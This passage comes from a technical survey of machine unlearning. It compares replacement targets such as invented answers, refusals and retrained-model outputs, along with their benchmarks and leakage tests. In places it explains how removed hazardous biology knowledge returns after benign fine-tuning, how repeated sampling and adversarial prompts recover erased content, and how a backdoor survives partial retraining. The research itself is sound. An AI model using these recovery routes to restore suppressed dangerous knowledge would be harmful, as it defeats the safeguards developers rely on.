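The method also protects other facts in the same text. Wattenbach's page mentions that Rantzau is in Holstein, and because only his name changes, the targets for that fact stay roughly the same. The method kept general performance high without a retain set. Its large improvement over the 2023 method is less certain than the effect of adding names, because the 2023 code was unavailable and Liu and colleagues had to rebuild that method from its description.

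### AltPO

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, train models to give specific invented answers. Their method, AltPO, shows the model a question with its true answer and asks it for an alternative answer with different but plausible facts. In one example from TOFU, an author's father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. The model's alternatives made the father a florist, a dentist or an audiologist, and the mother a chef, a financial adviser or a vet.

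AltPO uses the same DPO loss as refusal training, but with an invented answer as the preferred reply, and adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+ = y_a,\; y^- = y_f) \;-\; w_r\,\mathbb{E}\,\log p_{\theta'}(y_r\mid x_r)$$

Here y_a is the invented answer, y_f is the true answer, and y_r is the correct answer to a retain-set question x_r. The weight w_r sets the strength of the retain term. The model trains on all five invented answers for each question.

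The table compares three methods of removing 20 TOFU authors: AltPO, NPO, and AltPO's preference loss used with refusals. The last column is the share of replies about those authors that GPT-4o mini judged coherent and consistent with the question. A clear refusal counts as coherent.

| Method | Preferred answer | Forget quality | Model utility | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | – | 1.00 | 0.62 | 100% |
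| NPO | None | 0.68 | 0.64 | 20% |
| DPO with refusals | "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 65% |
| AltPO | Invented | 0.74 | 0.62 | 86% |

All three methods pass TOFU's forget-quality test, so the main advantage of AltPO is that its replies make sense. The paper's ablation gives NPO 52% instead of 20%, still well below AltPO. AltPO's incoherent replies mostly came from small changes to an author's name. The refusal model sometimes produced fragments such as "hh alloof. hopefully." But when only two authors were removed, all of the refusal model's replies were coherent, compared with 83% of AltPO's, though the refusal model had lower utility (0.52 against 0.62).

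The comparison with refusals comes fairly close to testing the target alone, because the two methods use the same loss and retain term, and Mekala and colleagues tuned the settings of each.

Training a model to give invented answers doesn't by itself remove the true one. Training only towards the alternatives, without the true answer in the loss, kept replies coherent, but forget quality fell to around 10⁻¹². Plain fine-tuning on the alternatives did no better. Alternatives from a model that had never seen TOFU worked about as well as the model's own, so a developer can avoid using a model that might include true details in them.

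AltPO isn't clearly the best method overall. Dorna and colleagues, including two of AltPO's authors, later ranked eight methods and put SimNPO first, though they warned that the ranking procedure has limitations. SimNPO is related to NPO and doesn't use invented answers.

### Why a familiar style should need smaller changes

Mekala and colleagues argue that learning a fixed refusal requires larger changes to the weights because it is so unlike the model's usual answers. An invented answer can keep most of the original sentence.

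Suppose the true answer is "Her father is a civil engineer" and the invented one is "Her father is a florist". The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and both answers begin with "Her father is a". Those four words contribute equally to both halves of the preference loss, so their contributions cancel. Training therefore acts only from the point where the facts differ, whereas with a refusal it acts from the first word.

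The size of the change needed at that point also differs. If "florist" has a probability of 0.001, raising it to 0.5 adds 6.2 to the natural logarithm of that probability. If "I" has a probability of one in a million as the first word of an answer, raising it to 0.5 adds 13.1.

These numbers are only illustrative, and Mekala and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved. As expected, their training curves were steadier with AltPO than with refusals. But similarity between invented and true answers can also slow learning. In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) found the two so alike that the preference loss provided little training signal, and they had to fine-tune on the invented answers first.

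CiPO applies the idea to reasoning models by having the model invent an answer and then write a chain of reasoning that leads to it. In each round, the preference loss trains the model to favor this reasoning and answer over its current output, so training keeps targeting the leaks that remain.

Li and colleagues tested it on private details about real public figures. For the reasoning column, a judge scored how much of the removed material the model's reasoning revealed.

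| Method | Removed facts answered | Leakage in reasoning | Retained facts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 0.79 | 79% |
| Refusal in the answer only | 5% | 0.64 | 10% |
| Reasoning that ends in a refusal | 55% | 0.53 | 50% |
| CiPO | 32% | 0.44 | 81% |

CiPO preserved the retained facts far better than either refusal method, but the model still answered about a third of the questions about removed facts. The retained questions used in the test also appear to be the ones it trained on, which would inflate the scores in the last column. In the paper's TOFU experiments, every refusal method scored zero on school maths problems. A damaged starting model that Li and colleagues say they had replaced also scored zero, so that part of the comparison is hard to trust.

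### False statements about real people

Inventing a biography for one of TOFU's fictional authors harms nobody, but using AltPO on a real person would train the model to make false statements about them. For example, someone might ask a developer to remove their old bankruptcy from a model, and the model might then invent a fraud conviction for them. The instruction to change the facts requires the alternatives to be plausible but not harmless. CiPO trains models on invented details about real people, and its discussion of ethics covers leakage but not the false claims.

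Invented answers can also mislead users. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked a model about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks, after RMU had removed the relevant knowledge, and the model made up a description. Under their definition of honest unlearning, any plausible substitute for a removed fact is dishonest because it misleads the user more than admitting uncertainty would. None of the nine methods they tested trains on invented answers, so their objection to such answers rests on their definition and is not a finding about AltPO.

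One defence of invented answers is that removing information leads to wrong answers anyway. Yoon and colleagues call hallucination an expected result, since retrained models also hallucinate. Some methods also produce invented answers unintentionally. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that a model steered away from a memorised fact often gives a plausible but wrong one instead. Its explanation is that steering removes the fact but leaves the person and the question intact. But a developer who trains a model on a particular false claim has chosen that claim, which is harder to defend than an accidental error.

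Mekala and colleagues raise the problem of confident misinformation themselves, and their answer is to train on several alternatives. They measured the average probability that the model assigned to its own replies about removed authors:

| Invented answers per question | Forget quality | Confidence in replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

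The retrained model's confidence was 0.89, so variety makes the unlearned model less sure of its invented answers. A user who sees only the text would still read a definite statement. Mekala and colleagues suggest filtering out low-confidence replies during generation, but they did not test this. With confidence at 0.78, many false replies might well pass the filter.

### Whether inventing spreads

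Training a model to invent facts about one person might also teach it to invent facts about others, much as refusals spread. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B with real public figures. The last column gives the share of cases without hallucination on HaluEval, a general test unrelated to the removed people.

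| Method | Trained towards | Removed facts answered | Retained facts answered | No hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 92% | 92% | 71% |
| NPO | Nothing specific | 35% | 73% | 66% |
| DPO | Refusals | 45% | 69% | 92% |
| DPO | Invented passages | 37% | 41% | 45% |
| Fine-tuning | Invented passages | 62% | 53% | 38% |
| AltPO | Invented answers | 28% | 53% | 45% |

Ye and colleagues describe the two DPO rows as differing only in the preferred answer. Training on invented answers removed slightly more of the target knowledge than training on refusals, but it did much more damage to other knowledge and roughly halved the HaluEval score. The refusal model's score of 92% is probably too high, since refusing can count as not hallucinating. On a second model, Mistral-7B, refusals lowered the score from 82% to 72% and invented answers lowered it to 34%.

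This seems to contradict AltPO's results on TOFU, where utility did not fall. The retain loss probably explains the difference. Mekala and colleagues added one to prevent similar damage they had seen in an earlier DPO experiment, while the objectives that Ye and colleagues give have no retain term. Running AltPO with a retain loss and measuring hallucination on unrelated questions would help settle this.

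Ye and colleagues attribute part of the damage to contradictions between invented passages. If a model writes each passage separately, Stephen King may be born in Beijing in one and Tokyo in another. Nearly half the pairs of such passages pushed the weights in opposing directions, compared with fewer than a tenth of pairs of true passages. Ye and colleagues then wrote one consistent false profile per person and generated 500 passages from it. After fine-tuning on these, the model answered 38% of questions about the removed facts instead of 49%, with retained facts almost unchanged at 57%. When even a tenth of the passages came from the old set, the improvement in forgetting disappeared.

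When the removed concept is a real person, a consistent invented profile makes the main objection worse, because the model learns a complete false biography instead of spreading its probability across varied alternatives. Ye and colleagues also did not report whether consistency reduces hallucination on HaluEval.

A safer option is wording too general to be false, such as "She has written several books" for a novelist. None of these experiments trained on deliberately vague answers. The nearest tested alternative is Liu and colleagues' average over 20 names, which usually produces a statement that the information is unavailable. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes another approach by Tan and colleagues that adds a fallback such as "I'm not sure" to the training objective, so that the model doesn't replace the removed information with a new falsehood. Invented answers seem reasonable for a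 fictional wizard, but for living people either of these approaches looks like a better starting point.

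## The output of a model never trained on the material

If a developer wants an unlearned model to match one retrained without the forget set, the right output is whatever the retrained model would produce, so the developer doesn't have to choose a replacement target. That output could be a wrong answer, an admission of ignorance, or the correct answer if the same fact appears in the remaining training data.

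### The retraining definition

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The formal definition therefore compares distributions over models. Let Θ′ be the model that an unlearning method returns, and let Θ_R be a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. As Yoon and colleagues state it in their position paper, exact unlearning requires

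$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

where 𝓛 is the distribution over possible weights. Large models rarely meet this standard, so approximate unlearning allows a distance of up to τ:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

The distance can compare the weights themselves or the models' outputs on a set of prompts. A common version comes from differential privacy, a way of limiting how much one person's data can affect a result. For every set S of possible models, it requires

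$$\Pr[\Theta'\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R\in S]+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\Theta_R\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta'\in S]+\delta$$

Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and 10% of retrained models would give a removed author's birthplace correctly. The share of unlearned models that give it correctly must lie between about 8.1% and 12.1%. A method that reduces the share to zero fails because it makes correct answers too rare.

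### Why refusal and suppression don't qualify

Most of the methods in earlier sections don't aim to meet this standard. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, RMU and maximum entropy as obfuscation, and refusal training as policy enforcement. They class *Who's Harry Potter?* as knowledge editing, which seems a little harsh, since its training targets estimate what a model that had never read the books would predict.

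In one of their examples, a company trains a model on another developer's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove it. The company could train the model to refuse every question in that dataset. The model would then pass a test that checks only those questions, but it would keep any general mathematical skill it gained from the data, which a model retrained without the data would lack.

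Refusal can also remove too much. If a fact about an author appears in documents that the developer may keep using, a retrained model can still answer questions about it. An unlearned model that refuses those questions moves away from this ideal, even though its leakage score improves.

Yoon and colleagues accept that keeping a model from disclosing something is a useful and often sufficient goal. They would even tolerate the word "unlearning" with a qualifier, as long as researchers tie it to a specific guarantee. They object that researchers promise to remove the data's influence but then report only that the model stopped giving the answers.

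A weakness of this definition is that it takes the forget set as given. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that had learned a backdoor, a hidden trigger, from poisoned training images. They assumed that the developer knew of only 10% of the poisoned images. After retraining without those images, the attack still worked 76–100% of the time, because the model learned the trigger from the other 90%. The definition counts this as perfect unlearning, although the developer wanted to remove the backdoor. Editing a single layer lowered the attack's success rate to 1.5–7.8%, although the trigger remained in earlier layers.

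### How TOFU tests for a match

TOFU compares the unlearned model with its retrained reference using the truth ratio, which is the average probability of the false answers divided by the probability of the true one. Maini and colleagues first adjust each probability for length by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a four-token answer and an eight-token answer then both score 0.5, although the longer one is 16 times less likely.

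Suppose the five false answers to a question score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, an average of 0.15. If the true answer scores 0.50, the truth ratio is 0.15/0.50, or 0.3, and the model scores the true answer well above the average false one. If the true answer also scores 0.15, the ratio is 1, and the model scores the true answer no higher or lower than the false ones on average.

Every question in the forget set gives one ratio per model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two collections. For each value x, it finds the share of each model's ratios that are no greater than x, and its statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares:

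$$D = \sup_x \big|F_U(x) - F_R(x)\big|$$

Here F_U is the share for the unlearned model and F_R the share for the retrained one. With five questions, the ratios might be:

| Model | Truth ratios |
|---|---|
| Unlearned | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 |
| Retrained | 0.55, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 |

At x = 0.5, the share is three fifths for the unlearned model and zero for the retrained one. No other value of x gives a larger gap, so D = 0.6. Rearranging the formula in Maini and colleagues' appendix gives the p-value, which is the forget quality:

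$$p \approx 2\exp\!\Big(-2D^2\,\frac{nm}{n+m}\Big)$$

where n and m are the numbers of ratios from the two models. In the example, p is about 0.33. (The formula is only a rough guide for samples this small.) The unlearned model passes the 0.05 threshold easily, even though its ratios are visibly lower, because five questions are too few to establish a difference.

The number of questions matters just as much in the real benchmark. For the same mismatch of D = 0.2, the formula gives:

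| Authors removed | Questions | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0007 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 |

An unlearned model that differs from its reference by the same amount in both cases would pass when two authors are removed and fail badly when 20 are. Forget-quality scores are therefore comparable only between methods that removed the same number of authors.

The test detects large differences. When Maini and colleagues compared a model trained on all the authors with one retrained without 20 of them, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁹. It was between 0.77 and 0.99 when they compared retrained models with one another on authors that none of them had seen. They chose the truth ratio partly because two models retrained from different random seeds can assign different raw probabilities to the same answer.

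But passing the test is weak evidence that two models behave alike. The test pools all the questions, so an unlearned model with the right ratios on the wrong questions would still pass. The test also uses only probabilities, so a model that writes gibberish can pass, as one maximum-entropy model did.

Output tests alone cannot show that a model no longer contains the removed material. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that any model has a possible counterpart with identical outputs whose hidden layers also contain everything the original model learned. In a classifier, deleting the output for "airplane" reduces recognition of airplanes to zero but leaves every hidden layer unchanged.

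They suggest comparing the unlearned model's hidden layers with those of several retrained models. A model that has never seen an airplane may still represent airplanes differently from birds and ships, so the right result isn't zero information about airplanes. If an unlearned model's layers contain less of this information than a retrained model's do, the method has removed too much.

### What a retrained model writes

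Yuan and colleagues examined how TOFU's retrained model answered questions about authors it was never trained on. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, it described her father as a renowned makeup artist and her mother as a research scientist. In the removed biography, her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed.

The replies had an average ROUGE score of 0.41 against the true answers. Much of this overlap is probably in phrasing, as with the base model's 0.36. A refusal scores close to zero, so on this measure it is further from the ideal than a fluent wrong answer.

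Yuan and colleagues criticize NPO for insufficient unlearning. After nine passes over two authors, an NPO model had a forget quality of 0.92, but its ROUGE score was 0.42, and 11 of its 40 replies still implied the true answer. The retrained model, however, gets almost exactly the same ROUGE score.

The 11 replies are harder to judge because Yuan and colleagues don't report the same measure for the retrained model. GPT-4o classified 74% of that model's replies as hallucinations, and the other 26% must include both lucky guesses and admissions of ignorance. If most were lucky guesses, the retrained model would also imply the true answer about a quarter of the time, and NPO would have reached its goal.

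### Whether this is a good goal

Yuan and colleagues think this output is a poor target for language models, partly because nobody can find every passage about a subject in a huge training set. Without that, nobody can build the true retrained model or predict what it would write. They also object to the hallucinations such a model would produce. A false biography can do harm, and a person who asked for a removal can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from the unlearning or from the model's ordinary unreliability. Yuan and colleagues recommend that an unlearned model either avoid the subject or openly show that it lacks the information.

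Yoon and colleagues reply that a model never trained on the material would also give wrong answers. Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of certain data, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will be accurate or stay silent. If the developer also wants the model to abstain, that is a separate policy and needs its own test. Because retraining is expensive, they accept substitutes such as a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint, provided that researchers report what the substitute can't show.

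Whether a retrained model is the right comparison depends on the request. A court that orders a company to remove stolen data wants the data's influence on the model removed, so the right comparison is a model retrained without it. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop discussing them is concerned with its behaviour, and a retrained model doesn't help if it invents a career for them.

The figure of 74% may also overstate how often a retrained model must hallucinate. TOFU's reference model trains on at least 180 obscure authors, and every question about them has a definite answer. This teaches it to answer confidently about obscure people. A model that had never seen the removed material might admit ignorance more often if its training also included questions it should decline.

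### Held-out data as a substitute for retraining

When no retrained model exists, a developer can estimate how the model treats material it has never seen. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) does this for image classifiers with a method called ReGUn, which needs a held-out set of labelled images that the model never trained on.

For each update, ReGUn takes a batch of images to forget and counts how many belong to each class. It then draws the same number of held-out images from each class and averages the original model's predictions for them:

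$$q = \frac{1}{|B_h|}\sum_{x\in B_h} p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)$$

where B_h is the batch of held-out images and θ is the frozen original model. The average q is the replacement target for every image in the forget batch B_f:

$$\frac{\lambda_f}{|B_f|}\sum_{x\in B_f}\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_r\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

The retain term is ordinary training on the images to keep, and λ_f and λ_r set the strength of the two terms.

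Suppose the forget batch contains three cats and a ship. The original model gives three held-out cats probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for "cat", with the rest on "dog". It gives a held-out ship 0.95 for "ship" and 0.05 for "airplane". The average is 0.60 for "cat", 0.24 for "ship", 0.15 for "dog" and 0.01 for "airplane". All four images in the forget batch get this average as their target, so the model is trained to call the ship a cat.

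This is far from what a retrained model would do. The effect is stronger in a large random batch from CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes makes up about a tenth of the images, so the average is close to the uniform target, although Mirlach and colleagues say their target isn't uniform. A retrained model recognises 94% of the forgotten images correctly, while ReGUn's final model recognised 97%, presumably because the retain term kept training it on what each class looks like.

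The method nevertheless nearly matched retraining in several tests. The table shows results for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, after a random tenth of the training images was removed. An attack score of 50% means an attacker can only guess whether an image was in the forget set. The last column gives the average difference from the retrained model, in percentage points, across the three measures shown and accuracy on the retained images.

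| Method | Forgotten images recognised | New images recognised | Attack score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 59.5% | 59.3% | 50.3% | – |
| Original model | 100.0% | 61.0% | 86.4% | 19.6 |
| SalUn | 64.4% | 49.9% | 55.8% | 7.0 |
| Bad Teacher | 61.1% | 55.7% | 28.2% | 7.0 |
| AMUN | 53.0% | 51.1% | 55.4% | 5.9 |
| ReGUn | 63.3% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 3.1 |

Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate a deliberately incompetent one on the forget set, and AMUN trains on adversarially altered images. ReGUn has the smallest gap to the retrained model, but its accuracy on new images was more than six points lower. When only 1% of the images had to be forgotten, SalUn had a smaller gap than ReGUn (3.7 against 5.8). These comparisons are between whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the target.

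Mirlach and colleagues isolated one part of it by changing the model that supplies the predictions. Using the retrained model instead of the original made almost no difference, with an average gap of 3.0 in both cases. Averaging over a batch removed about 90% or more of the disagreement between the two models. This is convenient for a developer who has no retrained model, but it also means the target contains very little of what retraining would change.

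Removing a whole class is harder. Mirlach and colleagues found that in this case the retrained model gave a better target than the original. This is because an original model that has learned about airplanes also recognises new photographs of them, so its predictions for held-out images differ from those of a model that never saw the class. The same problem would affect most of the removals in earlier sections, where the aim is to remove a concept rather than a handful of examples.

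### Invented facts as a substitute

A developer can ask a language model about invented facts, which it can't have learned. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 50 questions and answers about such facts. They compared the language model's predictions at the tokens that state the invented facts with its predictions for 50 real facts.

Earlier entropy measurements showed that the model's predictions were much less certain for the invented facts than for real ones, but the probability was still concentrated on a few tokens. The most likely token had an average probability of 0.25, compared with 0.68 for real facts, and the five most likely tokens together had 0.51, compared with 0.89.

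Their method, KARU, starts from the retraining ideal. For each token v, the ideal reward would be

$$r^*_v = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)}{p_{\theta}(v)}$$

where p_ref comes from a model that never learned the fact. If the current model gives the true birthplace 0.68 and the reference gives it 0.02, the reward is −3.5. A town with 0.02 under the current model and 0.10 under the reference gets +1.6. Training would then bring every probability to its proper level and stop.

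In practice, p_ref is unavailable, so KARU's −1 penalty for the fact and +1 reward for refusals only roughly preserve the sign. The invented facts don't supply p_ref either. They serve only to justify the extra term that raises entropy, and nothing in that term limits entropy to the level measured for invented facts.

The reward for refusals also departs from the ideal. Xu and colleagues reason that the reference model should give refusals a high probability because earlier work treats refusing as the desired behaviour. But TOFU's retrained model mostly invented answers, so KARU's reference is closer to a model that never learned the fact and also tends to refuse when asked about it.

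On RWKU, the benchmark about real people, KARU lowered the overall leakage score to 22.6, compared with 32.5 for RULE, an earlier method that rewards whole replies. This shows that KARU suppresses facts well, but RWKU has no retrained model to compare against, so the result can't show whether KARU's predictions resemble those of a model that never learned those facts.

### Lowering only the true token

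Another approach needs no extra data. Self-distillation methods such as UNDIAL and Unilogit take the model's own prediction, reduce the score of the true token, and train the model towards the result. If z_v is the score of token v and y is the true token, the simplest version is

$$z'_y = z_y - \gamma, \qquad z'_v = z_v \;\;(v\neq y), \qquad q = \mathrm{softmax}(z')$$

The other tokens keep their proportions and share the probability that the true one loses. Unilogit sets the reduction so that the true token ends up with the probability it would have under a uniform distribution over all K tokens:

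$$z'_y = \log\sum_{v\neq y}e^{z_v} - \log(K-1)$$

Here is an invented example for the next word after "She was born in", with K = 32,000:

| Token | Original prediction | Target with γ = 5 | Target with y at 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| True town | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.00003 |
| Second town | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Third town | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| All others | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Training toward this target has a definite endpoint, unlike gradient ascent. It also keeps sentences fluent, because the likely alternatives usually fit the context.

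The weakness is that the alternatives come from a model trained on the forget set. If that model learned that the author's family lived in a small region of Kuwait, its second and third choices of town may both be in that region, in which case the target still reveals the region. A retrained model's answers would vary more widely. The unlearned model may also give a single confident false answer, much as with AltPO, though here nobody chose that answer.

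### Image models whose text encoder knows the word

Retraining a text-to-image model without the material can mean retraining only the image network or retraining the text encoder as well. Early versions of Stable Diffusion take their text encoder from CLIP, a separate model that OpenAI trained on its own captioned images. If a developer removed every picture of Grumpy Cat and retrained only the image network, the encoder would still have learned what the name refers to.

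Bhattacharjee and colleagues met the same problem with image classifiers that support exact deletion. A classifier they built on features from an existing network reached 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the deletion guarantee covered only the data they had used themselves. With features they designed by hand, the guarantee covered every weight in the model, but accuracy fell to 49%.

For "Grumpy Cat", the retrained image network would likely draw an ordinary cat, because the encoder probably places the name near other cats and the network can draw cats. The cat might even frown, since both the encoder and the network have learned the word "grumpy". In that case, the retrained model's output would be much closer to a near substitute concept than to the unconditional output.

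The small model that Fan and colleagues retrained without airplanes, however, has no text encoder and takes class labels instead of sentences. It drew unrelated images for "airplane" because nothing in its training had given that label a meaning.

The best available evidence from a large image model comes from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. In Gandikota and colleagues' test, it generated 417 images with exposed body parts, about three times as many as remained after ESD. The filter may have missed some pictures. The model may also have generated nudity by combining what it had learned about bodies, skin and the words in the prompt.

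Version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, so this isn't a clean test of retraining. But if a model trained without explicit images would behave roughly like version 2.0, ESD removed more nudity than the formal ideal requires. Most developers would be pleased with that, because they want a model that doesn't draw nudity (a policy goal, in Yoon and colleagues' terms), and matching a retrained model would leave them with hundreds of unwanted images.

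### When the earlier model is still available

Even a perfect match with retraining doesn't guarantee privacy. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) studied language models retrained from scratch without the forget set when the earlier model was also available. Access to both models made the removed data easier to extract, in some cases doubling the extraction success rate. The result held on the TOFU, WMDP and MUSE benchmarks and on a dataset of simulated medical diagnoses.

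Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect with their exact deletions. They measured how well an observer could tell which records were gone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The observer did no better than chance with only the new model, but with both models scored 0.95 when 250 records had been deleted together and 0.9998 for a single record. Scores across other datasets and features ranged from 0.89 to 0.98.

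This matters most for models with downloadable weights, because a developer can't recall the copies that people already have. A replacement target that imitates retraining more closely can't solve the problem, because the retrained model has it too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that hiding which records someone asked to delete would require adding noise.

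## What can be recovered under each target

An unlearned model may stop giving an answer but still contain it. People can check by rewording the prompt, asking many times, or training the model a little further and asking again. If the replacement target affects what stays in the model, these checks should recover less under some targets than under others. If it affects only the model's first reply, they should recover the content under any target.

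### Six unlearned versions of one model

The 2026 test that found a loss of safety refusals also measured how much hazardous biology knowledge remained in six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model answered 73.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The tester fine-tuned each version on school maths problems, which contain no biology, and then ran WMDP and MMLU again. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and ILU is an addition meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. The last column gives the share of lost biology accuracy that returned after the fine-tuning.

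| Version | Trained towards | WMDP biology, before and after | MMLU, before and after | Regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Random activations | 28.1% → 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% | 92% |
| RMU with ILU | Random activations | 34.0% → 57.8% | 65.3% → 59.4% | 61% |
| GradDiff | Nothing specific | 26.4% → 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% | 59% |
| NPO | Nothing specific | 26.8% → 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% | 48% |
| NPO with ILU | Nothing specific | 27.2% → 44.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% | 37% |
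| Refusal with answer preservation | "I don't know" | 35.2% → 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% | 14% |

The RMU model regained almost all of its biology performance while its general knowledge declined slightly, so most of the biology must have still been in the model. GradDiff's gain is weaker evidence of this because the model's MMLU score was at chance before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning seems to have repaired the whole model.

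Refusal may look like the most durable target partly because the model was getting worse overall. The refusal version had already lost much of its general ability, and the maths training lowered its MMLU score by another six points, which could hide a recovery in one subject. It also started ten points above guessing, so its unlearning was less complete. ILU reduced RMU's recovery from 92% to 61% without changing the target, a larger difference than that between RMU with ILU and plain NPO.

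Refusal gave a similar result in a second test, which involved no further training and recovered 19% of the lost accuracy, compared with 57–64% for NPO and the two RMU versions.

The tester read a sample of the explanations for answers that had changed in this second test. The reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. In the rest, the model picked the right letter but wrote something irrelevant or contradictory. Some of this poor reasoning is damage from unlearning, because even on questions these versions had answered correctly all along, the reasoning was sound only 60–63% of the time. A smaller check after the maths training found similar results. If the 40% rate also held there, only about 17 of RMU's 41 regained points would come with sound reasoning. NPO wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so its higher score may be of little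 use.

Even so, the maths result is a concern for developers who publish their models' weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally undo unlearning.

### Why one reply understates leakage

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a fact that is missing from one reply may appear in the next. In a 2026 test of a LUNAR model, a single try produced the removed answer about 5% of the time, and sixteen tries produced it at least once about 30% of the time. If every try on every question had an independent 5% chance, the figure for sixteen tries would be

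$$1-(1-0.05)^{16} \approx 0.56$$

The observed 30% is much lower, probably because the 5% is an average over questions that leak at very different rates. Three invented cases have the same average:

| How the 5% is spread | At least one leak in sixteen tries |
|---|---|
| Every question leaks 5% of the time | 56% |
| 30% of questions leak one time in six, the rest never | 28% |
| 5% of questions always leak, the rest never | 5% |

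The middle case comes close to the LUNAR result, though other mixtures would fit too. If the middle case is roughly right, most of the removed facts are well hidden and a minority can be recovered after a few attempts.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this directly. Their score is the expected leakage of the most revealing of k replies. To estimate it, they generate n = 200 replies to each question. If each reply either leaks or doesn't, and c of them leak, the chance that a random k of them include a leak is

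$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 10 of 200 replies leak, a random draw of k = 16 of them has about a 57% chance of including at least one leak. The table gives the averages on TOFU, where a reply leaks if it implies the true answer.

| Model | 1 try | 16 tries | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 72% | 89% |
| Retrained | 17% | 45% | 62% |
| GradDiff | 26% | 65% | 84% |
| NPO | 21% | 56% | 75% |
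| Reisizadeh and colleagues' method | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

The retrained model never saw the removed authors, so its apparent leaks are lucky guesses. NPO leaks about 4 percentage points more than the retrained model in one try and 11 points more in sixteen, so testing a single reply misses most of the real leakage. The LUNAR test had no retrained model for comparison, so some of its 30% may also be guesses.

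The method in the last row of the table uses the same forget loss as GradDiff, with no replacement target, but it keeps collecting replies that leak and adding them to the forget set. As a result, leakage within sixteen tries fell from 65% to 1%, and performance on the retained authors did not suffer. This is too much forgetting by the retraining standard, but it shows that leakage depends heavily on which phrasings the forget set covers, even when the target stays the same.

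Repeated sampling may be especially effective at recovering removed answers from models trained to refuse. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that once a model produces the first token of a removed answer, it assigns much higher probability to the tokens that follow. Refusal training mainly changes the start of the reply, so those later tokens can remain likely once the first one appears.

### Removed concepts under other image prompts

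In *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 varied prompts for each of ten removed concepts: three artists' styles, three cartoon characters, three celebrities and nudity. The table shows how often the concept still appeared.

| Method | Trained or edited towards | Styles | Characters | Celebrities | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
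| Original model | – | 65.5% | 85.5% | 68.5% | 37.7% |
| ESD | Away from the concept | 10.3% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 15.2% |
| UCE | A substitute | 37.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 19.6% |
| MACE | A substitute | 18.9% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| AdaVD | Nothing specific | 34.7% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 38.2% |

All four methods worked well on characters and differed most on styles and nudity. No target gave the best results for every kind of concept. UCE and MACE both replace the concept with a substitute, but UCE left twice as much of the styles and three times as much nudity as MACE. A gentler edit doesn't explain UCE's leakage, because UCE also damaged other artists' styles, which were recognisable in only 14% of its images, compared with 64% for the original model.

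Harder tests for nudity changed the order of the methods. Moon and colleagues ran four, which used adversarial prompts, altered embeddings or extra noise during generation. Failure rates ranged from 43% to 96% for ESD, 43% to 99% for UCE and 3% to 83% for MACE, so a developer who ran only the test with the 3% result would have thought MACE nearly perfect. Moon and colleagues' own method, CASE, did best overall, with failure rates of 3% to 35%. CASE has no named replacement. It removes directions found in the cross-attention layers' activity while the model generates the concept, whereas UCE works from the embedding of the concept's name.

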